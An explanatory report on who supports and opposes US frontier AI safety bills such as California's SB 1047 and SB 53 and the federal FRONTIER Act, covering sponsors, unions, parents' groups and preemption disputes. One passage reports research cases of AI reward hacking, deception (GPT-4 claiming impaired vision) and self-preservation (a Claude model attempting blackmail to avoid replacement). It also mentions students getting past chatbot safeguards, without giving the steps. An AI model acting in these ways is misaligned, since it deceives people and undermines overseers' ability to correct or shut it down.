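# Who backs frontier AI regulation and why: civil society, labour and the coalitions for and against AI safety laws

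## What are these fights about, and what does it mean to back a bill?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, legislators in several US states and in Congress have written bills to regulate the companies that build these models. Supporters include labour unions, actors, women's and parents' groups, employees of the AI companies, and organisations worried about AI catastrophes. Most of the industry's trade associations, many investors and some elected Democrats have opposed the bills. There is also a fight in Washington over whether Congress should stop states from passing such laws.

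### Rules for those who build AI and rules for those who use it

A company trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations, or operations, over text, images or other data until the model's internal values, its weights, produce useful output. Most legislators have used the number of these operations to separate the few models that worry them from the many that do not. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing that September. The state's earlier bill, SB 1047, also covered operators of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, according to the same committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The smallest such cluster, at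 its theoretical top speed, would need eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, from 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, sorts companies mainly by how much they spend. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists thresholds of $1 billion in AI development spending over three years for the "large" tier and $10 billion for the "very large" tier. Both tiers also have a revenue test.

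The harm at issue is catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

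Frontier AI safety bills consist of developer rules, which require those who build models to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and, in some versions, hire an outside auditor. Use rules, by contrast, apply to whoever uses AI, such as an employer screening job applicants, a landlord, an insurer or a film studio.

A group can care a great deal about one kind of rule and hardly at all about the other. If a hospital lets software set nurses' shifts, a nurses' union that wants a say over the software needs a use rule, because a bad rota falls far below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties in one incident. An AI safety organisation, meaning a group whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, fears some things that could happen inside the company, before any customer has used the model. A rule for employers or landlords would not cover these, but SB 53 does, because it requires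 large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from models that they use internally.

### How an outside group acts on a bill

Suppose a California senator introduces the Model Audit Act, an invented bill that would require large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. A small AI safety organisation came up with the idea, drafted the text, found a legislator to introduce it and now works to get it passed. In California, that organisation is called the bill's sponsor and the senator is called its author. (In Congress and most states, "sponsor" means the legislator.) Sponsoring a bill shows more commitment than anything else a group does inside the legislature. Few groups do it, because it takes up staff for most of a year, usually requires a paid lobbyist, and ties the group's reputation to the result. SB 1047 and SB 53 had three sponsors each.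 Encode Justice, a youth-led AI advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy, sponsored both.

Before the first hearing, other groups write to the committee, and its staff list them as for or against the bill. Each listing is a registered position. It commits the group publicly, but the group may have put in months of work or sent a single email, and a union with its own lobbyist in the state capital registers positions on many bills. The lists can also be out of date when a bill is amended. In its SB 53 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before.

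A trade association that dislikes a bill's audit clause but could accept the rest can register as "oppose unless amended", promising to drop its opposition if the bill's author makes the changes it names. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), took that position on SB 53.

Testifying takes somewhat more work, because the group must find a credible witness, prepare that person and accept questions in public. The time available is short, however. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), an entry in the news organisation's database of California legislation, records 55 minutes of discussion in the Assembly's privacy committee and 42 in its judiciary committee. The bill then got 15 minutes on the Assembly floor and two in the Senate's final debate, so much of the persuading presumably happened elsewhere.

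Signing a joint letter is the easiest way for most organisations to take a position on a bill, because somebody else writes it and the signer has no further obligations. A contract lobbyist, by contrast, commonly costs thousands of dollars a month. Signing is riskier for some individuals. An engineer who signs against an employer's wishes may be risking a career, and voters and donors can hold a signature against an elected official. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states took that risk when they opposed a federal freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

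The two sides then bargain over amendments. The trade association offers to go neutral on the Model Audit Act if the author removes the audit, and the sponsor has to decide whether a published plan without an auditor is still worth having. Bargaining can reveal more about a group's priorities than its letters do, because the group has to give something up. In SB 53, the author dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff attributed these changes to opposition concerns.

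Supporters bargain too, and may disagree about when to stop. The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer group on technology policy, now supported the FRONTIER Act after its sponsors narrowed the clause overriding state laws. This is a sponsor's account of its own success, but it describes a specific trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI regulation, welcomed changes to the same bill but still objected to that clause in its statement *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*.

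If the Model Audit Act passes both houses, the governor can sign or veto it. A group that lost in the legislature can still ask for a veto, which takes more persistence than sending the first letter. CCIA opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

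The last form of backing is election spending, which can cost far more than all the others combined. The money usually goes through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The spending is meant to influence the next legislature as much as the present one, since members who saw a colleague lose may vote differently. Many civil-society groups are charities and cannot take part directly. Federal tax law bars charities from campaigning for or against candidates and limits their lobbying, which is one reason so many have a sister organisation with "Action" in its name.

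### What a federal law can do to a state law

Suppose the Model Audit Act is in force and Congress passes a law on the same subject. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law displaces conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), distinguishes express preemption, which Congress writes into the statute, from implied preemption, which courts infer from the statute's structure and purpose.

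California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, shows what is at stake. In June 2026 two members of the House published a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed AB 2013 among the laws the bill would preempt. California could not have enforced the requirement while the preemption lasted, and smaller developers would have had no federal reporting duty in its place.

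Under floor preemption, a milder form, Congress sets a minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, gives the federal Clean Water Act as an example. The minimum wage works the same way. The federal rate is $7.25 an hour, according to the Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage*, but if a state requires $15, workers covered by both laws get $15. A federal ceiling, by contrast, bars states from setting stricter requirements.

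The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and so would override the Model Audit Act. In November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a minimum standard that states could exceed, which would let the Model Audit Act survive if it were more protective than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide that. Comparing audit rules is harder than comparing two wages, because a narrow audit every year is not clearly more or less protective than a thorough one every two years.

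Savings clauses shield named categories of state law, which can include rules on the use of AI. The FRONTIER Act has one for rules on deployers and users. Even with that clause, a union that cares only about the workplace would be taking a risk if it ignored the dispute. Adkins and colleagues point out that courts may find implied preemption even where a state law falls outside the wording of a preemption clause. A court might also read "developer" broadly enough to cover an employer that adapts a model for its own use.

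### Shared beliefs and shared interests

Political science offers two ways to think about groups that turn up on the same side. The American political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed the first, the advocacy coalition framework, in the late 1980s. An advocacy coalition is a set of people and organisations, often including officials and researchers as well as lobbyists, who share beliefs about a policy problem and coordinate over many years. Sabatier ranked these beliefs by how hard they are to shift. General values, such as how far to trust government, are the hardest. Beliefs about the specific problem come next, including how serious it is, what causes it and whether the state should step in. This second group of beliefs holds a coalition together. Details such as the size of a fine are secondary, and members will trade them away to protect the rest. Sabatier looked at periods of a decade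 or more, and frontier AI bills have less than three years behind them, so it is too early to say whether their supporters form a coalition in this sense.

Bruce Yandle, an American economist, described a different kind of alliance in 1983. Some southern US states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day each week without lawful competitors. "Bootleggers and Baptists" now refers to groups that want the same rule for different reasons, one of which is usually profit. The groups need not coordinate, since the bootleggers benefit when politicians repeat the Baptists' argument in public. In disputes over AI, the phrase is often an accusation, typically that a large company backs safety rules because they would burden its rivals. Supporting that accusation requires evidence that the company stood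 to gain and that this motivated its position.

A committee's list of supporters doesn't show whether an alliance rests on shared beliefs or on convenience. For SB 53, committee staff named civil society, labour, AI safety groups and Anthropic, a developer the bill would regulate, in a single sentence. The groups' conduct over time is better evidence. Groups that share beliefs should work together again on the next bill and accept losses on secondary points, while an alliance of convenience should break up when an amendment removes the clause one partner wanted. This evidence can still mislead, because a group may drop out for lack of money or staff.

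### The main bills and federal actions, 2024 to December 2026

- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols and outside audits.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, California's narrower law on transparency and incident reporting.
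- **11 December 2025:** President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law.
- **12 February 2026:** The White House declares its opposition to Utah's HB 286, a frontier transparency bill that then dies in the state senate.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House publishes a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
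- **14 May 2026:** Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices, as Broadband Breakfast reports.
- **After 7 May 2026:** Governor Ned Lamont signs Connecticut's SB 5.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release the draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year limit on its preemption.
- **By July 2026:** Illinois's SB 315 joins the California and New York laws on the list of state frontier-safety statutes at which Trahan's office aims federal preemption.
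- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress, a result that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, connect with voters' concern about AI and data centres.
- **19 November 2026:** Trahan outlines a FRONTIER Act with floor preemption; by the end of the month she has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

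## Why do AI safety organisations sponsor these bills, and why do other civil-society groups join or hold back?

Four organisations sponsored California's two main frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Three work only on AI. The fourth, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality and joined for its own reasons.

### The sponsors and what they wanted

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity run by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. In 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that the world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, and several hundred researchers and company heads signed it. The Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53, though some of the same people were behind both bills. Nathan Calvin was the Action Fund's senior policy counsel during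 the first campaign and had become Encode's general counsel by the second.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode AI, then called Encode Justice, in 2020 while she was at high school. She wanted to campaign against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments of defendants. The group later took up catastrophic risk. Much of its work is recruiting other groups. In a July 2025 press release, Encode AI (2025) claimed that in a month and a half it had led five open letters against a federal ban on state AI laws, with more than 150 organisations represented.

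The Secure AI Project, a newer policy group, took the Action Fund's place among the sponsors of SB 53. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside presented the bill as a way to see how developers keep their systems secure.

In public, the sponsors talked about cyberattacks, power grids and biological weapons. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047 and relied partly on anonymous sources in the campaign, described the bill more bluntly as a step against "AI-caused existential catastrophes". The two descriptions are compatible, since an engineered pandemic could be both a biological attack and an existential catastrophe. But existential risk motivated many of the bill's most committed supporters, which the press releases did not convey.

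Economic Security California Action is the state affiliate of a national group best known for promoting guaranteed income. Its main interest in the bills was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups that cannot afford to train large models. SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to price their services transparently and without discriminating between customers. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, February 2024), which announced the bill, quotes the group's director, Teri Olle, on a market dominated by a handful of companies. She didn't mention weapons or loss of control. Economic Security California Action (2024) argued that AI built to serve the public could not rely on the business practices that corporations had used to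 amass power.

According to Astral Codex Ten, somebody apparently struck a deal to put CalCompute and the safety groups' proposals into one bill. This is hearsay, but it fits the texts of the bills. The two parts of SB 1047 could have stood as separate bills, and SB 53 began in 2025 as whistleblower protections plus CalCompute, with safety plans and incident reports added that July. By September Olle was also making the safety argument, though CalCompute still came first in Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025). SB 53 only sets up a consortium to design CalCompute and report by January 2027, and even this depends on the legislature providing money. No amendment removed CalCompute, so nobody knows whether the group would have kept supporting the legislation for its safety rules alone.

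Two other organisations matter more in Washington. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It is best known for a March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also registered support for SB 53, a far milder measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads, works mainly on federal bills. Its mixed response to the FRONTIER Act reflects the safety groups' dilemma in Congress. They want federal rules for developers but may have to give up state rules to get them.

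### The case for regulating developers

The fullest official statement of the safety case is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a July hearing. It starts with how quickly AI has improved. Five years earlier, language models could barely write sentences at a preschooler's level. Progress has come mostly from using more computing power, and staff cited a projection that training some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much computing power as in 2023. If capability keeps rising, models that can do serious harm may arrive before anyone has agreed how to test for them.

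One route to harm is misuse. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students explored whether chatbots could help people without specialised training to cause a pandemic. Within an hour they had got round the safeguards and obtained the names of four candidate pathogens, methods for making them, and a list of DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. The exercise did not test whether a novice could have used this information in a laboratory, or how much of it the students could have found with a search engine.

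Staff also cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity. In six hours it produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The experiment supports concern about AI in general better than it supports these bills, because the system was specialised and a threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered it. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered.

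Harm could also come from a model that nobody is misusing. Developers train many systems by rewarding success at a task, and a system can earn the reward in ways its makers did not intend. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, once trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to score points by circling a harbour and crashing into other boats instead of finishing the race. In a later test, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had impaired vision so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. In another, researchers told a Claude model that an engineer was about to replace it and gave it information about the engineer's affair, and the model tried to blackmail the engineer. Committee staff acknowledged in 2025 that these behaviours came from research settings and that experts disagreed about what they implied.

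One reason for the law to bind developers rather than users is that malicious users would ignore it. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of Meta releasing a model that al-Qaeda then adapts for terrorism. A rule for users would work only if al-Qaeda obeyed it. The argument is strongest for openly released models, which a developer cannot recall. Developers also know more than anyone else about what their models can do. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer.

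Large developers had already promised to test their models and publish safety policies, so supporters had to show why promises weren't enough. Wiener argued that nobody can enforce them. Hendrycks noted that companies were already testing under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which a later president could rescind (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Fortune). President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic added that without a common legal duty, developers could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

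The hardest question is when to regulate. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led an international scientific report on AI safety that described an "evidence dilemma". A rule based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for firm evidence may leave no time to act if capabilities jump. Safety organisations favour acting early because they regard a catastrophe as irreversible and the cost to a few rich companies as small. This reasoning is more persuasive for SB 53 than for SB 1047. SB 53 requires large companies to publish a plan, which costs them little even if the fears are groundless. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a mistaken judgment could have kept a useful product off the market.

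The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 but gave a reason for each of its parts. It said governments need disclosures to follow the risk, incident reports to intervene before an accident grows, and whistleblowers to find out whether companies are complying. Whistleblowers became more important when the bill's author dropped outside audits. But the same amendments removed protection for contractors, including the outside testers who might notice a problem first.

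Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, gave these arguments much of their authority. Both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind current AI. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far the technology would come, and asked for "legislation with real teeth". Bengio said that systems above a certain capability could threaten democracies and public safety, and that developers should test them and apply suitable safeguards. In August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation and stressed that it contained no licensing regime.

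A year later both men endorsed SB 53. Hinton called transparency "an important step", and Bengio pointed to recent experiments in which models blackmailed and cheated to avoid being shut down. Their endorsements carried weight because neither was defending a company's product, but there was no consensus among leading researchers, some of whom, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, had opposed SB 1047.

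### Why parents' and women's groups joined

Concern about social media explains more of the wider support than concern about biological weapons does. ParentsTogether Action (2024), which claims to represent more than three million families, told Newsom that parents were always playing catch-up with threats to their children and that SB 1047 was a rare chance to act first. A year later, Encode AI (2025) and Design It For Us, a youth campaign on online safety, made the same comparison with social media in a letter supporting SB 53, which they sent with 21 other groups. These included Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and technology, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. The signers argued that if similar rules had existed when social media began, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research, could have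 come forward years earlier.

That comparison supports transparency as a method better than it supports SB 53's rules. The law protects employees who report either a danger arising from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's requirements. Evidence that a product was making teenagers depressed would not have met the first test, however many teenagers were affected, because the harm would not have come from a single incident of the kinds SB 53 lists. The signers accepted a law that left out most of the harms they campaign on, presumably because they wanted a precedent for regulating the same companies.

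The National Organization for Women (NOW) made a similar choice. Before the veto, it told Newsom that California's AI safety standards would "change the world" (National Organization for Women, *One of California's most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill*, 2024). Its president, Christian F. Nunes, then condemned the veto in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, arguing that the harms of unregulated AI would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women, and recalling how people had used social media as a weapon of hate. NOW seems to have cared mainly about whether large technology companies would have to answer for the harm they cause, since SB 1047 was not about online abuse.

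*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) also lists the Latino Community Foundation among the bill's backers, though this claim comes from the bill's sponsors rather than the foundation. ParentsTogether and NOW wrote in September 2024, after the legislature had passed the bill, so their letters could influence the governor's decision but not the text.

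### Which groups put present harms first

A group could back a developer rule without making it a priority. Common Sense Media registered support for SB 53, and Bruce Reed, its head of AI, called it a "smart, targeted step". In the same month the organisation was campaigning for its own bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children. In Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support*, the organisation's founder, James Steyer, named three young people whose deaths he linked to AI. A bill about harm to children is easier to explain to parents than one about capability thresholds, and families said this harm had already happened. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October.

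TechEquity Action, which works on technology's effects on workers and tenants, supported SB 53 even though the law does not address hiring software or rent-setting algorithms. Several privacy groups, including Oakland Privacy and the Center for Digital Democracy, also supported it. Other groups focused on rules for how AI is used. The Consumer Federation of America's *Broad Coalition Urges Gov. Newsom to Sign AB489* describes a letter from 19 consumer, digital-rights, children's and health-worker organisations supporting a bill on misleading medical advice from chatbots. The bill had passed the legislature unanimously.

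The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the consumer group Public Citizen, NOW and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) registered neither support for nor opposition to SB 53, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This is weak evidence of their views, because national groups often leave state bills to local allies, and EPIC has since defended state AI laws in general against federal attempts to override them. Still, the absence of the ACLU, the best-known civil-liberties organisation, suggests that SB 53's coalition was broader on child safety than on civil rights.

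### Does talk of catastrophe distract from discrimination and surveillance?

Some people who work on those subjects distrust the safety organisations' whole approach. The disagreement became prominent in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential critique of large language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

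They object partly because a legislator who spends a year on engineered pandemics has less time for software that wrongly rejects job applicants. They also object that warnings of catastrophe can help AI companies. Critics who describe a company's product as powerful enough to end civilisation are also advertising it, and a law about future disasters can make the company look responsible without affecting its current products. Astral Codex Ten recalled socialists accusing safety advocates of being technology companies' stooges for this reason. Its author first took this as a routine insult, but came to think that some of the accusers had meant it.

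Wiener replied that other bills in the same session dealt with algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. "You can't do everything in one bill," he told Goldman. When Bengio endorsed SB 53, he asked legislators to take severe risks seriously "alongside other existing and emerging threats", claiming that the two agendas can coexist.

California's record gives some support to this reply. In September 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, the children's chatbot bill and the medical-advice bill within weeks of one another, so passing a frontier bill evidently did not stop it from passing other AI bills. AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, stalled that month. Competition from SB 53 is not an obvious explanation, because AB 1018 would have affected far more businesses and so had more opponents. The stronger version of the critics' complaint is that safety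 donors and staff could have worked against discrimination instead, and the record cannot show what might have happened if they had.

People who opposed any rules for developers could also use the present-harms argument. Ng told Goldman that he would welcome regulation to stop non-consensual deepfake pornography, and the start-up founder Daniel Jeffries said that practical legislation should address particular uses. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Groups such as NOW might have welcomed the veto if this had been their main concern, but Nunes accused Newsom of siding with Big Tech.

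The SB 1047 fight seems to have softened some of the left's hostility towards AI safety advocates. The socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* covered the bill sympathetically, and *Current Affairs* editor Nathan Robinson wrote that using AI tools had changed his mind about their power. Astral Codex Ten argued that the two camps had moved towards each other. It said that safety advocates now worried about nearer dangers such as bioterrorism and inequality, and that their fight with Silicon Valley billionaires had made them more credible to the left.

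Some people sympathetic to the safety movement disliked the prospect of a broader coalition. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, warned the movement against an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He suggested splitting the bill up and pursuing audits, whistleblower protections or transparency instead. SB 53's sponsors kept its text close to Ball's list and made no concessions to campaigners on discrimination or copyright, but they still won support from unions and children's groups.

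### The effective altruism charge

Opponents of SB 1047 also attributed its support to money. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members give priority to the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), has drawn mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Goldman reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, the parent of one of the bill's three sponsors. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" when shown a list of the bill's EA-linked supporters, including groups that Tallinn had funded.

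Critics infer that a few donors paid for the appearance of a movement. The connection is real and goes beyond grants. Astral Codex Ten reported that an acquaintance of its author had explained AI risk to Wiener some months before he took up the issue, although the *New York Times* traced the bill to discussion evenings Wiener had attended in San Francisco. After the veto, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, thanked readers who had written to Newsom.

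SB 53's list of supporters also overstates how many independent groups back the bill. Three of its 56 entries are Encode under different names, and about a dozen others are organisations that focus mainly on severe harm from AI. Donors who care about AI risk are a likely source of money for such organisations, so they can't be assumed to be independent of one another.

The same list makes it hard to believe that EA donors bought the whole coalition. It includes about as many groups for children, parents and young people as AI safety organisations, along with unions and the University of California. Many of these groups had been criticising technology companies for years before frontier AI bills existed. Astral Codex Ten joked that Economic Security California Action "isn't part of our conspiracy", and the group does have different aims. Hinton and Bengio had made their reputations long before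 anyone proposed these bills.

Hendrycks faced a separate accusation that he stood to profit from regulation because he held shares in an AI company. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave away the shares, which were worth about $20 million. He also argued that venture capitalists would have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". He may be right about some investors, but that doesn't resolve the question about his own side's donors.

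The funding charge is strongest when it concerns the capacity to campaign. Drafting a bill, employing lawyers and recruiting allies for most of a year takes money, and without donors worried about AI catastrophe, California might never have debated a bill like SB 1047. Showing that donors bought the wider coalition would require different evidence, such as a women's or parents' group that reversed its position after receiving a grant. Neither Tan's remark nor Goldman's reporting included such evidence. Legislators could not have checked this from the committee's list of supporters because it did not name their funders.

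## Why do labour unions support rules on frontier AI?

Three labour organisations registered support for SB 53 in September 2025: the California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents most of the state's unions; SEIU California, whose members include care workers, cleaners and public employees; and a district council of the Iron Workers, a construction union. The bill dealt with engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. It did not stop employers from using algorithms to fire people, which was the AI problem that many more California unions were working on that year.

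### What unions ask for first

The California federation belongs to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, whose affiliates have nearly 15 million members. In the summer of 2025, after the Senate rejected a federal moratorium on state AI laws, the AFL-CIO set up a task force to help state legislators regulate AI and automation. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation and co-chairs the task force, warned against letting AI become "our next NAFTA", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. NAFTA, the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, made it easier for companies to move factory work to Mexico.

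That October the federation published its first set of principles on the subject. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight priorities, the first of which is collective bargaining. The federation wants employers to negotiate with workers before introducing new technology, and to provide notice, income support and retraining if jobs disappear. It also fears that employers will use AI against unions, for instance with surveillance systems that alert managers when somebody says "union".

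The next priority is to limit how employers use software to manage workers. Workers should know what data an employer collects about them, and the employer should collect it only if they opt in. A human should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal against those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Nurses and others in safety-critical jobs should be able to overrule the software without being punished. The remaining priorities include copyright, union-run training, government purchasing and civil rights.

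Most of these rules govern how AI is used, but a few would apply to developers. The AFL-CIO wants companies to test AI systems before and during use, and it wants whistleblower protection for workers who report harm. It also wants AI companies to be liable, with large financial penalties, when their systems hurt workers or the public. That goes well beyond SB 53, which fines developers for failing to report or for breaking their own safety frameworks but does not compensate people harmed by their models. Biological weapons and loss of human control do not appear in the AFL-CIO's principles.

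The AFL-CIO nevertheless calls this programme "AI safety", a phrase it used repeatedly when it launched the principles. A union leader and a safety researcher can therefore both ask a legislator for strong AI safety laws and mean quite different laws.

The same priorities appear in a letter that 40 organisations sent to Congress on 28 April 2026, published as the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, led the letter with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. The signatories asked for a national baseline of worker protection and wanted any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". They praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labour-market data, but did not ask for safety plans, incident reports or audits of frontier models.

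Even so, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the letter, alongside SEIU, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the Communications Workers of America and several other unions. The Future of Life Institute had added its name by 7 May, after the letter went to Congress. By signing, the safety organisations were supporting labour's agenda, and their obvious common ground with the unions was the defence of state laws.

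### Why did they back a bill about catastrophes?

The California legislature's records don't show why labour unions supported SB 53. In its September analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed Anthropic's letter as the argument in support. The Senate's floor analysis used one from the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor. Both analyses list the same three labour organisations as supporters but quote none of them. The Iron Workers' support is especially hard to explain because the union seems to have given no public reason for it. UFCW, which represents grocery and food workers, appears on neither list.

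Even less is on record for SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named no union when it summarised the bill's support in June 2024. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA later wrote to Governor Newsom, but no letter explaining the position of SEIU, UFCW, the Iron Workers or the state federation is readily available. They may have written one, since unions send legislators many letters that are never made public. What they wanted from developer rules has to be inferred from what union leaders said elsewhere and what the unions did.

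Unions may have been worried about public safety, like the bill's sponsors. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Gonzalez came close to the sponsors' language when she said in the AFL-CIO's launch statement that unregulated AI posed "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Read literally, this warns of extinction, but labour leaders also use "existential" more loosely. In 2026 Gonzalez and the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, held a press conference in Sacramento about "existential risks". The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* explains these as lost or worse jobs, threats to workers' safety and privacy, and infringements of civil and labour rights.

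Unions' concern for the public is often hard to separate from their concern for jobs. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters, who represent drivers, have argued that autonomous vehicles threaten both, and they back a bill that would require a human safety operator in each vehicle. The bill would protect their members' work whether or not it made the roads safer. The motive is easier to identify with SB 53, which saved nobody's job. The three organisations' support for it is some evidence that they took the public danger seriously, though registering a position is very easy for an established union.

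Unions might instead have supported SB 53 to gain allies for their own bills. In the same session, the state federation was campaigning for SB 7, a California bill on automated management. But no AI safety organisation, including SB 53's three sponsors, was among the 37 organisations that signed the main public appeal for SB 7, a letter asking Newsom to approve it. Only the state federation, SEIU California and TechEquity Action both signed the letter and are listed as supporters of SB 53. The safety groups could have helped in other ways, and not signing the letter does not mean they opposed the bill. Still, the first visible joint work is the letter of April 2026, sent after President Trump's executive order had threatened state laws of both kinds. The alliance looks more like a response to that common threat than the reason for labour's support of SB 53.

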